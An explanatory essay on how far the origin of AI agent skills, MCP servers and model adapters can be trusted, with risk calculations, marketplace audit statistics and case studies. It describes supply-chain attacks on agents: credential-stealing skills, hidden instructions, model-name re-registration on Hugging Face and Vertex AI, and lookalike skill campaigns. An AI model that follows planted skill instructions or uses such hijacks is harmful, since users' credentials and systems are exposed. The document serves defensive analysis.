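# Trusting AI skills, tools and model adapters by their origin

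## What does an agent rely on when it trusts a component's origin?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out tasks, such as reading files, running programs, sending email and searching the web. Developers extend agents with components, meaning anything from a third party that an agent loads to gain a new ability. Reading each component before loading it takes time and some expertise, so the usual shortcut is to judge it by its origin, meaning who published it and which channel it came through.

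Components include agent skills, MCP servers, plugins and model adapters. An agent skill is a folder with a natural-language instruction file, SKILL.md, and optional scripts, which an agent loads when a task calls for it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic released in November 2024 so that every AI application would not need its own connector for every service. A plugin in ChatGPT described a remote web service that the model could call, while in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it is a bundle that can carry skills. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that alters the behaviour of a base model. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are much thinner matrices.

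*SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), defines a skill as a tuple (C, π, T, R): a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for when to stop, and an interface for calling it. A tool, such as a web search, is by contrast a single operation with a fixed interface and makes no decisions. A skill's publisher therefore supplies a procedure and the rule for when an agent should use it.

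Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. A day later the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified", and guessed that it would end up with the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had just set up that body under the Linux Foundation, with MCP among its first projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic donated the standard to the foundation on 22 October 2026. According to its *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the company handed over the name, logo, domain and GitHub organisation, and engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other firms now maintain the standard as individuals. By the time of the donation, more than 70 agent platforms supported it, publishers had released 1 million skills, and users had installed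 skills nearly 280 million times. Versioned releases and security guidance for people who write and install skills were still on a proposed roadmap.

### One skill, from publication to update

In a hypothetical example, a developer with the account name paperclerk writes a skill called pdf-forms, which fills in PDF forms. The skill's folder contains a SKILL.md file, a longer guide to form-filling, and a Python script. Dana, a bookkeeper, runs an agent on a work laptop and wants to stop filling in forms by hand.

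When paperclerk publishes the skill, it decides everything: the instructions, the script, the skill's name and description, and its own account name. Publishing can be very easy. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, accepted submissions from any account more than one week old.

The operator of a marketplace then decides whether to list the skill and how high to rank it. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 30,000 skills on ClawHub and more than 546,000 on a second registry, SkillsMP, as of March 2026. ClawHub scans the skills it hosts, while other directories work more like an index. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, better known as skills.sh, offers a one-line install command that takes the name of an owner and a repository, so Dana would get whatever paperclerk's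 repository held when the command ran.

Next, Dana decides whether to install pdf-forms, and she relies on a listing that paperclerk wrote. A colleague can also make that decision for her, because Claude Code looks for skills in the project's own folder as well as in a personal one. If the colleague adds pdf-forms to a shared project, everyone who works on that project gets it. On the Claude API, a skill that one member uploads is available to the whole workspace, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Agent Skills*.

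At start-up the agent copies each installed skill's name and description, about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill, into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before anything the user types. Weeks later Dana asks the agent to fill in a tax form. The model compares her request with the descriptions, selects pdf-forms, and runs a shell command to read SKILL.md. That file refers to the form-filling guide, so the model reads the guide too, and then runs the script. Only the script's output enters the model's context, the text it works from, so the model acts on the result without having seen the code. Dana could also call the skill by name, as Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains, but usually the model selects it based on paperclerk's description.

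A new version of paperclerk comes out in the spring. The developer, or whoever controls the account by then, decides what goes into it. How the new files reach the laptop depends on Dana's tools, but the standard does not require a new approval because, as Li and colleagues point out, the approval attaches to the skill's identity and not to one version of its contents.

Dana made one of these five decisions. She would need evidence linking the files to a publisher to base it on something better than the listing's appearance.

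### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any length. If someone changes one comma in SKILL.md, its hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. Dana can therefore check whether two copies of pdf-forms match by comparing their hashes. But she also needs to trust the source of the hash she compares against, because an intruder who replaces a file on a download page can also replace the hash shown there.

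Public keys remove or at least move that weakness. The developer's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that paperclerk keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign the skill, the software computes the hash h of the files and combines it with the private key to produce a signature s. Dana's software uses the public key to check s against h, and the check succeeds only if someone with the private key made s for exactly that h. An intruder who alters the files cannot produce a matching signature without stealing the private key.

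A successful check shows that someone who held a certain private key signed these exact bytes. It does not give that person's name, or show that they wrote or even read the files. Anyone can generate a key pair in a second and sign malware with it. Dana also still has to find out that this public key is paperclerk's, which is a smaller version of the problem she started with. For skills, signature checking is mostly hypothetical, because the standard requires neither signatures nor hashes. Li and colleagues judge that signing would work within the existing specification, and they mention one curated registry that already does it.

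### Four claims in one phrase

The phrase "from a trusted source" combines at least four claims about pdf-forms: the publisher is who they say they are (identity), the files are the ones the publisher released (integrity), the publisher means Dana no harm (intent), and the publisher is skilled enough not to harm her by accident (competence).

Evidence of identity ranges from worthless to fairly good. A label is worthless by itself. In *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, ramimac notes that anyone can describe a skill as "verified" or "official", and whether anyone polices those words depends on the marketplace. Anthropic bars "anthropic" and "claude" from a skill's name field, a sensible rule that protects only Anthropic. An account login shows that the same account published two things, and a signature shows, more reliably, that the same key signed them. Neither identifies the publisher until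 someone has checked who is behind the account or key, and Li and colleagues found no skill marketplace that ties publication to a verified identity.

Cryptography is best at verifying integrity. A matching hash or a valid signature shows that the folder did not change in transit, provided that the reference hash or public key is genuine. But this check covers only the folder. If SKILL.md sends the agent to a web page for the latest tax rules, or the script installs the newest release of a library, what the agent reads or runs can change while every hash stays the same. Anthropic warns that even trustworthy skills can become unsafe in this way.

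There is no direct test of a publisher's intent. Dana can look for years of harmless releases, or for a legal name and a business that the publisher would not want to lose. A signature helps a little, because it makes a release hard for the publisher to disown later. But a good record belongs to an account or a key, and a thief who takes over the account also gets its record. An outsider's review of the code is only indirect evidence of intent, because it examines the files rather than the publisher. Popularity is weaker evidence than any of these, since attackers have used automated accounts to inflate downloads and ratings.

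Discussions of trust tend to leave out the publisher's competence, and they probably shouldn't. Li and colleagues describe skills whose scripts call for software packages that do not exist, because a language model wrote the script and invented a plausible package name. An attacker who registers that name gets code onto the machine of everyone who runs the skill. This can happen even if the publisher is honest and correctly identified and no one has tampered with the files. It is hard to say how common carelessness is compared with malice. One audit that Li and colleagues cite found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of 42,447 skills, while another, which Wang and colleagues cite, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 0.16%. The samples and methods differ, and confirming an attack is much harder than flagging a weakness, so the gap only suggests that carelessness is more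 common. Evidence about competence includes tests, independent audits and a history of fixing problems quickly. A verified name is evidence of competence only if its owner already has a reputation for careful work.

### Plugins, MCP and skills compared

How much Dana needs these claims to be true depends on what harm the component could do if they were false. Li and colleagues compare three successive ways of extending a model, and the potential harm increases from the earlier ones to the later ones.

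| | ChatGPT plugins (2023–2024) | MCP servers (since November 2024) | Agent Skills (since October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the publisher supplies | A manifest that lists typed operations | Typed tool definitions with prose descriptions | Free-form instructions and optional scripts |
| Does the declaration bind? | Yes | In part: it limits what the agent can request, not what the server does internally | No |
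| User's approval | Per conversation | Once, at installation; further prompts are up to the client | Once, at installation, for all later sessions |
| Review before publication | Mandatory | None required | None required in the major community marketplaces |
| Where the code runs | On the provider's servers | On a remote server or the user's computer | In a managed container or on the user's computer |
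| Expertise needed to publish | High | Medium | Low |

The manifest is the important row. A ChatGPT plugin came with a machine-readable list of operations, and the model could not call anything outside the list. A user who was wrong about the publisher could still know the limits of what the model would do on the plugin's behalf. A skill needs only a name and a description. Its author may add a field, allowed-tools, that lists the tools the skill should use, but the standard does not require a runtime (the software that runs the agent) to act on it. Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tool use, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it. The user looks at what the skill declares, which Li and colleagues call 𝒟, but grants it everything the agent can do, which they call 𝒜.

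The skill's instructions also have unusual authority. Li and colleagues place them at operator level, the authority a model gives to the business or developer that deploys it. In practice, the agent follows them without asking the user to confirm each action, and nothing marks them as written by a stranger. Models and runtimes differ in how they handle skill instructions that contradict the user's request.

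The comparison may be slightly too favorable to plugins. Li and colleagues base their account of the mandatory review on a third-party write-up by the company CustomGPT, not on OpenAI's own rules. The manifest limited the calls that the model could make, but it did not control what the provider's server did with the data it received. The text that a plugin returned still went into the model's context, where it could influence the next step. Plugins also failed as a product. Writing one took programming skill, typed calls could not express a long procedure, few people used them, and OpenAI shut them down on 9 April 2024. Skills are less constrained, which makes them risky but is also a large part of why a million of them exist.

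A sandbox, an enclosure that limits which files and network connections a program can reach, can make up for some of this. The standard leaves sandboxing to each runtime. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) accepted a sandbox platform, Alibaba's OpenSandbox, on the same day as Agent Skills, but as a separate project. Sandboxing differs widely even within one company. On the Claude API, Anthropic runs skills in a container that has no network access and can't install new packages. On claude.ai, the company's chat product, network access may be full, partial or absent, depending on user and administrator settings. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the computer. Li and colleagues note that Claude Code has since added modes that isolate files and network, but users have to turn them on. So if the script in pdf-forms secretly collected passwords, it would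 find none of Dana's in the API's container and could not send anything out, but on her laptop it might do both, even with the same publisher, files and signature.

### "Only from trusted sources"

Without a binding declaration or a guaranteed sandbox, vendors rely on origin instead. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the post that introduced the format, recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing the rest before use. The company's documentation is stricter and defines trusted sources as Anthropic itself and the user.

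That is a sensible safety rule, but taken literally it excludes nearly everything in the public registries, including pdf-forms. A user who still wants a stranger's skill is advised to audit it, which means reading every bundled file and looking for unexpected network calls or file access. This is good advice for those who can follow it, but someone who has read and understood every file hardly needs to know where the skill came from. Origin matters to people like Dana, who cannot judge a Python script and wants the skill anyway. The advice does not tell her which strangers count as trusted, who decides that, or on what evidence.

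Older systems establish trust in three main ways. Under trust on first use, Dana's software accepts an identity or a component at first contact and flags a problem only if it later changes. Under a central authority, Dana and many others accept the approval of one body, such as a marketplace operator or a certificate authority (a company that vouches for who owns a key). In a web of trust, participants vouch for one another, and Dana's software decides whether to trust paperclerk based on the chains of vouching that connect Dana to paperclerk.

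## How much does origin say about safety?

Each of these three methods gives Dana evidence about a publisher but doesn't establish whether the files are safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much that evidence should change her estimate of the risk. The formula needs three inputs: how common malicious components are, what share of them comes from established publishers, and what share of benign components does. Nobody has measured all three inputs for agent skills, so the numbers in this example are assumptions.

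If 0.5% of components are malicious, a registry of 100,000 contains 500 malicious components and 99,500 benign ones. If established publishers, meaning those with a long public record, released 5% of the malicious components and 40% of the benign ones, they released 25 malicious components and 39,800 benign ones. The chance that a component from an established publisher is malicious would then be 25 in 39,825, or about 0.06%.

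In symbols, with M for malicious, B for benign and E for an established publisher:

P(M | E) = P(E | M) × P(M) / [P(E | M) × P(M) + P(E | B) × P(B)]

The ratio of P(E | M) to P(E | B), called the likelihood ratio, determines how much the evidence changes the odds of malice. Here it is 5% to 40%, or one eighth, so an established name, which Dana can look up in a minute, divides those odds by eight.

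Attackers control one of the inputs, the share of malicious components that carry an established name. When users install freely from established publishers and hesitate over everyone else, attackers have a reason to steal or copy those publishers' names. If they respond by placing half of their components under such names, 250 of the 500 malicious components carry one, and Dana's risk is 250 in 40,050, or about 0.6%. That is above the 0.5% she started with, so an established name is now slight evidence of danger. The threshold is 40%, where attackers use established names as often as honest publishers do and the name carries no information.

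| Share of malicious components under established names (assumed) | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a component from an established publisher | 0.06% | 0.62% |
| Risk of a component from anyone else | 0.79% | 0.42% |
| Chance of at least one malicious component in 200 from established publishers | 12% | 71% |

Attackers on older registries do target established packages. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 on npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages. In each, attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages, 41 releases in all. Because all 12 cases are thefts, they can't show what share of all malware arrives this way, but by simple count it is probably well under half. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports a three-month search of PyPI that found 219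 confirmed malicious packages, during a period when 8,249 new packages appeared. Most of the 219 had names that imitated those of legitimate packages.

The assumption is pessimistic but not absurd. A count weighted by installations would suit Dana better than a simple one, and it makes established names matter more, because a poisoned release of a popular package reaches people who already use it, while most new packages reach hardly anyone. An imitation also belongs in the 50% if Dana can't tell it from the original.

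### Two hundred installations

Even a small risk per component adds up over many components. If each component independently has the same chance p of being malicious, the chance that at least one of n components is malicious is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 200 components from established publishers, that gives the 12% and 71% in the table. Two hundred components is a lot for one bookkeeper, but not for a company whose employees all extend their own agents.

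Real installations are not independent. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, includes 703 confirmed cases from ClawHub, published by just 50 accounts. This clustering does not change the expected number of malicious components (about 1.25 in 200 on the pessimistic assumption), but it tends to concentrate them among fewer users. Some users would load several from the same attacker and more would load none, so the 71% chance of loading at least one is probably too high for a typical user.

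Whether 0.06% or 0.6% is acceptable depends on what Dana has to lose. Let p be the probability that the component is malicious, V its value compared with doing without it, and L the loss if it turns out to be malicious. Installing it unexamined is worth roughly V − pL, so she should do so only if V is greater than pL. If a check costs c and catches a fraction d of malicious components, it is worth doing when dpL is greater than c.

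Suppose pdf-forms would save Dana $100 worth of time, and a malicious skill on the laptop with her clients' records would cost her $20,000. Suppose also that a $40 check catches 80% of malicious skills. These numbers are invented too. If the risk is 0.06%, her expected loss is about $13. She should install the skill without the check, which would reduce that loss by only about $10. If the risk is 0.62%, her expected loss is about $125, more than the skill is worth. The check would reduce that loss by about $100, so she should pay for it and install the skill if it passes. That leaves her about $35 ahead on average.

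Dana's best choice has changed because attackers changed their habits, which she can't observe. The skill, its listing and its publisher look the same as before. She can, however, reduce L by running the skill in a sandbox. If a malicious skill could cost her at most $1,000 there, the expected loss is about $6 even at the higher risk, and the publisher's record hardly affects the decision. The rule treats a tiny chance of ruin as equivalent to a modest certain cost, so a business that could not survive the loss should be more cautious than that.

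### Vulnerable, flagged and malicious

Whether 0.5% is a reasonable starting rate depends on what counts as a bad skill. Published figures run from 0.16% to almost 47%, largely because they count different things. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone could exploit, whatever its author intended. A flagged skill has triggered a scanner's warning. A malicious skill is one its publisher built to do harm.

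The audit mentioned earlier, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measured vulnerability. The team collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and removed duplicates, near-empty files, non-English skills and dead links. Their tool, which combined pattern matching with a language model's judgment, found a security weakness in 26.1% of the remaining 31,132. In a test on 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills.

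About half of the 26.1% reflects poor habits, such as not fixing the version of a library. Another 8.1% of all skills had ambiguous patterns, such as sending data to an outside address, and 5.2% had patterns that the team considers likely signs of malice, such as hidden instructions. "Likely" seems too strong, because when the researchers read the 87 skills they ranked as riskiest, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23. However, 7,353 of the collected skills had vanished before the analysis, and deleted skills probably include a higher proportion of malware.

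Scanners disagree so much that a flag means little by itself. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gathered 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, which hosts most of them. Scanner fail rates ranged from 3.79%, for the security company Socket's tool on skills.sh, to 41.93%, for OpenClaw's own scanner on ClawHub. The marketplaces host different skills, which could explain part of that gap, but five tools also disagreed when they scanned the same 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one tool and 33 by all five.

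Many of these alarms come from reading a skill in isolation. For example, a skill that reads stored passwords looks alarming until you see that it belongs to a password manager's repository. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore took skills that two tools had both flagged, sampled 3,000 pairings of a skill with its repository, and retrieved 2,887 of them. They had a language model compare each skill with the surrounding documentation and code, and only 15 pairings (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

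That is 0.52% of a flagged sample, not of all 238,180 skills, and its closeness to the 0.5% in the example is a coincidence. The method also has large gaps. It left out ClawHub, whose skills come without a GitHub repository, and the model received at most three code files per repository and 100 lines of each. An attacker could also write a repository that matches the skill. Two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign, but even if 15% were malicious, a sample that small would include none about one time in twenty. The study is good evidence that most flags are false alarms, but it can't show how much malware the scanners and the model both missed.

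To count malicious skills, someone has to examine what they do. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used pattern matching to narrow 98,380 skills from two registries to 4,287. They ran each of those in a sealed container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and file access for up to 60 seconds. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, which gives the earlier figure of 0.16%. The registries later removed or delisted all 157.

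The true rate in that collection is higher, but nobody knows by how much. The researchers rechecked a sample of 413 candidates that they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If the same share of all unconfirmed candidates were attacks, the rate would be about 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers, code that had not run within the 60 seconds. The paper does not count these as malicious, but if all such candidates were, the rate would be about 4%.

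Two other counts fall on either side of 0.5%. Wang and colleagues scanned 150,108 skills, flagged 620 and confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious. That is 0.27% of the skills scanned, and again a minimum. Snyk (2026), which sells security scanners, examined 3,984 skills in February 2026 and confirmed 76 as malicious, or 1.9%. Its sample came largely from ClawHub during an attack campaign, and Snyk counted copies of a malicious skill separately if they appeared under new accounts or names.

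Snyk's announcement also runs the three categories together. The headline gives 1,467 "malicious payloads", but according to the article, that is the number of skills with a security flaw of any severity, including leaked passwords and careless handling of web content. Confirmed malware made up about a twentieth of that number.

The assumed 0.5% is therefore within the range of confirmed rates, and someone could reasonably halve or triple it. That would halve or roughly triple both of Dana's risks, but it would not change whether an established name helps her, because that depends only on the likelihood ratio.

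### Do stars and downloads separate good skills from bad?

The likelihood ratio is harder to estimate, since none of these studies measured what share of malicious skills came from established publishers. Several compared signs of reputation with scanner results and found small differences. *Agent Skills in the Wild* found vulnerabilities in 35.2% of skills from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of "likes"), compared with 46.1% of skills from less popular ones. The odds of a vulnerability were therefore lower by a factor of about 1.6 in the more popular repositories. In the optimistic version of Dana's example, the odds of malice differ by a factor of almost 13 between established publishers and everyone else.

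Even that modest advantage may be unreliable. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21.44% of skills in repositories with over 1,000 stars had a flag from at least one scanner, slightly more than the 19.29% for all skills. The rate was lower, at 16.16%, for skills with over 1,000 installations. They also compared repositories that held flagged skills with 1,500 random ones and found no distinctive difference in size, age, activity or popularity.

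Download counts seem to be no better a guide to safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,500 ClawHub skills in *SkillProbe* and reported that over 90% of the most popular failed. Their audit blocks a skill at the first stage if it fails any one of several checks, so the high failure rate may reflect the strictness of the audit more than the safety of the skills.

All of these comparisons concern vulnerabilities and flags, but reputation may be a better guide to deliberate malice than to carelessness. One of the 15 most prolific publishers in *Agent Skills in the Wild* had an account only 68 days old, and the scanner flagged 55.8% of its skills. Still, the comparisons offer little support for treating stars as strong evidence of safety.

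A publisher's record also covers only what the publisher wrote. Skills call on other skills, software packages and outside services, which bring in their own dependencies. Jia, Zhao and colleagues traced these links across 1.43 million skills in *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026). More than 70% of the npm and PyPI packages they found came in through a reused skill and did not appear in the original skill's declarations. Of the links to MCP servers with possible vulnerabilities, 93.1% also came through a reused skill.

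In Dana's example, suppose the publisher she checked is established, but its skill loads five others from unknown publishers. On the optimistic assumptions, the chance that the first skill is malicious is 0.06%. The chance that at least one of the six is malicious is about 4%, and almost all of that risk comes from the five she didn't check.

### Why free names make newcomers suspect

People distrust new publishers, although having no record should in principle count neither for nor against them. Economic theory suggests that this distrust is unavoidable as long as names are free. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models a large group of players who meet in random pairs each round. If both players cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Everyone can see the history attached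 to a name, but anyone can switch to a new name for free. In each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them.

If names were permanent, players could punish anyone who had cheated in the previous round, so they would do better by cooperating. When players can change names freely, a cheater collects 2 points and comes back as a newcomer. Established players can deter this by cheating newcomers often enough that a player loses more by starting again under a new name than they gain by cheating. The group could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but then a single slip or one vandal would end cooperation for everyone.

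Honest newcomers face these dues too, which is the social cost in the paper's title. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each round. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. In a skill marketplace, dues might be low rankings, extra checks or a long wait for the first users. An honest paperclerk would have to accept them because nobody can tell a new developer from an attacker on a tenth account.

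An entry fee high enough to deter a well-funded attacker also shuts out hobbyists. ClawHub's rule that an account must be a week old is another barrier to entry, but a very small one. Friedman and Resnick preferred a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks the person's identity and then signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. The publisher stays anonymous but can't escape a bad record by starting over under a new name.

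The model makes marketplaces look safer than they are in at least two ways. It assumes that players see cheating as soon as it happens, but a malicious skill can go unnoticed for months. It also assumes that cheating always brings the same small gain, but a publisher with 10,000 users can attack all of them with one update. Dues that deter petty cheating may be too small to deter someone planning a single large theft.

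### One attacker with many names

Counting people is also less reliable as evidence when anyone can create new names for free. Suppose ten reviewers approve pdf-forms, and each independent approval halves the odds that it is malicious. Ten independent approvals would cut the odds by a factor of 1,024, but if paperclerk runs all ten accounts, the approvals should not change the odds at all.

In a Sybil attack, an attacker gains influence by creating many false identities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* concludes that, under realistic conditions, the members of a computer network cannot prevent this without a central authority. Two strangers can directly show that they are separate only by doing something together that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles in a limited time. Even with such a test, an attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest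 honest member can pass as ρ members. All members must also be tested at the same time, because otherwise an attacker could solve the puzzles one after another and pass as any number of members.

Letting accepted members vouch for new ones does not solve the problem. If the network admits anyone vouched for by q members, an attacker who controls q accepted identities can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. If honest members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with no more resources than the weakest honest member can obtain several identities by approaching a different group of q members under each name. Preventing both attacks would require that members have nearly equal resources, that they all test all identities simultaneously, and that q exceed the number of attackers in the entire network. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large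 system.

Counts of stars or reviews can still be useful evidence. The result concerns networks where no authority tells strangers apart, and most marketplaces have such an authority, if only because they require a GitHub account. Ten approvals are stronger evidence when it is harder for one person to open ten accounts. Douceur warned that systems often rely on an outside authority without acknowledging it, so a change elsewhere can remove their protection. For example, if GitHub made signing up easier, reviews on a marketplace that relies on GitHub accounts would become weaker evidence.

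## Can the name on a component be trusted?

A publisher's record is tied to a name, which on most platforms is just a short piece of text. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, labels each model as author/model, and GitHub labels repositories the same way. When Dana installs paperclerk/pdf-forms from skills.sh, only the word "paperclerk" in her command identifies the publisher.

In paperclerk/pdf-forms, the account name before the slash provides nearly all the evidence of origin, because only one account at a time can be called paperclerk, while anyone can have a repository called pdf-forms. The account name can still mislead Dana if it has passed to a new owner or closely resembles a name she knows. Software can also pick the wrong component without her involvement if it works out a name that an attacker has already registered.

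### Names that change hands

When an author deletes a Hugging Face account, the name becomes available again. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an attacker can register the old name and upload a model under the old title. Any software that still downloads the model by name then gets the attacker's version.

If the author deletes the account, requests fail until a stranger registers the name and recreates the model, so users have some chance of noticing. A transfer is harder to notice. Suppose a company buys a smaller one, moves its models to the buyer's account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing software keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. Once a stranger registers the old name and recreates the model, the redirect stops working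 and the same requests fetch the stranger's files, with no interruption for users to notice.

Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building and running models. Its catalogue lets customers deploy Hugging Face models in a few steps, and a green tick marks those that Google has verified as deployable. The researchers found several models in the catalogue whose author accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the vacant names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the container it ran in. The model still had Google's tick because the tick was attached to the name, even though nobody had verified the new files.

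The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent platform. The researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint that ran the model, which would have given an attacker a foothold in a customer's Azure account. They also found thousands of open-source projects, some well known, that refer to models by names a stranger could register. Kaggle, Google's data-science site, offered several such models in its catalogue, so a user could be exposed without visiting Hugging Face.

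After receiving the report in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocking their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano describe no comparable change by Microsoft or Hugging Face, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained. Google's scan may also miss a name that someone registered again between two scans, if it checks only whether the author exists.

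These were demonstrations, and the researchers removed their code afterwards. They show that two large platforms would run a stranger's model under a trusted name, but not how often criminals exploit this.

Skills have the same weakness, because most marketplaces point to GitHub instead of keeping their own copies. Publishers don't register on skills.sh. The site lists a skill after someone installs it using the command-line tool with usage reporting on. If paperclerk later renames its GitHub account, GitHub redirects the old address, but a stranger who takes the old name can replace the skill behind the listing.

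Holzbauer and colleagues checked how many listed skills were open to this. For abandoned repositories with at least five stars, they registered the vacant account name and tested whether GitHub would accept the old repository name, without creating the repository. They found seven vulnerable repositories, and 121 skills pointed to them, 77 on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory, a smaller marketplace. The researchers kept the account names so that no one else could use them, and reported the problem to the marketplaces.

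That is about 0.1% of the skills that the two marketplaces listed. The vulnerable ones on skills.sh were mostly obscure, with a median of 25 downloads, although one had 2,032. The true number of vulnerable skills is probably higher, because the team had to register accounts by hand and so skipped repositories with fewer than five stars. Outdated references in general are far more common. The team found that 21,800 skills in the marketplaces' indexes were no longer in the repositories that supposedly held them. Most of those cases are presumably routine housekeeping, but they show how quickly a listing can stop matching its contents.

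### Names that resemble another

An attacker can imitate a publisher's name instead of reusing an old one. In a campaign called TrojanPony, which began in July 2026, someone published "improved" copies of popular skills for coding agents. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the security company AIR Security found imitations of ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills, among others. The copies worked like the originals but also installed a program that steals passwords and access keys, using a genuine, signed updater from the text editor Notepad++ to load it.

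The word "improved" makes these names hard to police. A registry can look for names that differ from a popular one by a letter or two, but ponytail-improved isn't a misspelling. It is also normal in open-source software to copy someone's project, improve it and give it a similar name, so a filter strict enough to block ponytail-improved would block many legitimate projects too.

On 26 November 2026, AIR Security counted 487 public repositories that carried the malicious files. The figure is easy to misread as a number of fake skills. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), gives the breakdown:

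| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Surviving copies (forks) of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Repositories linked to a fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 51 |
| Legitimate repositories that the attacker had broken into | 20 |
| Fraudulent AI desktop applications | 3 |

A fork is a copy of a repository under another account. The account that first published the fake skills no longer exists, but 413 forks remained after it was gone, each under a different owner's name, so removing the attacker's account did little to remove the skills. The number of forks doesn't measure the number of victims, since a repository may have thousands of users or none.

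Star counts and security audits were also unreliable signs of trust. Five of the malicious repositories had a total of 2,482 stars, a number the researchers suspect the attacker inflated. One fake skill was still on skills.sh on the day of the count, and its page showed passes from three independent security audits. Dana would have seen a familiar-sounding name, signs of popularity and three clean audits, and the skill would then have worked as advertised.

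The 20 legitimate repositories belonged to one established developer, and one of them had about 3,300 stars. The attacker used a stolen access token, a kind of password for programs, to add the malicious files. ThreatRoundup's first piece of advice, to install only from the original author's repository, is sensible against ponytail-improved but would not have helped here, because these repositories were the original author's.

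FakeGit, an older and larger operation, relied more on imitating people. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) identified about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, of which more than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers. One account, Naveenkm007, copied the profile of an established developer, Naveenkm07, and published an MCP server under that identity. Another account copied awesome-claude-skills, a collection with more than 67,000 stars, but its copy had only 63. Anyone who saw both pages would have known which was the original, but to someone who saw only the copy, it would have looked like a plausible small project.

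The attackers used about 6,600 accounts for those 7,600 repositories, so blocking an account usually removed only one repository. This is a form of the problem in Friedman and Resnick's model, where people can easily take new names. Punishment hardly matters here, because a bad record can't deter a publisher who never planned to use the name twice.

Public registries then spread the false names further. Island, which sells a secure browser to companies, found more than 600 listings for the campaign's skills and servers on registries such as Glama and MCP Market. It couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted them or the registries had collected them automatically. Some registries also copied the attacker's installation instructions, including the download link. Such a listing repeats what the publisher wrote, so it isn't independent evidence about the publisher.

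The number of people such imitations reach is hard to estimate. Island measured more than 14 million downloads across about 200 FakeGit repositories, but that count covers the whole operation, and its largest examples include an HTML parser and a tool for reading CVs. In August 2026 the security company Zenity Labs reported that attackers had copied real skills under lookalike names on skills.sh. One family of copies had over 1.7 million installations, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, which notes that this is total downloads, not separate victims. Automated downloads could account for a good part of either number. Still, both are large enough that lookalikes deserve more attention than the re-registration of old names, for which the evidence so far comes mostly from researchers' tests.

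Taking down a lookalike also doesn't protect people who have already installed it. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that anyone who had installed one still had to delete it.

### Names that software can guess

Attackers can exploit a name that software generates, even if no one misreads it. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), also from Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw in Google's software kit for Vertex AI. When a customer uploaded a model without choosing a storage location, the kit built the name of a storage bucket (an online folder) from the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, and project IDs are often public, so an attacker could work out the name and create the bucket first.

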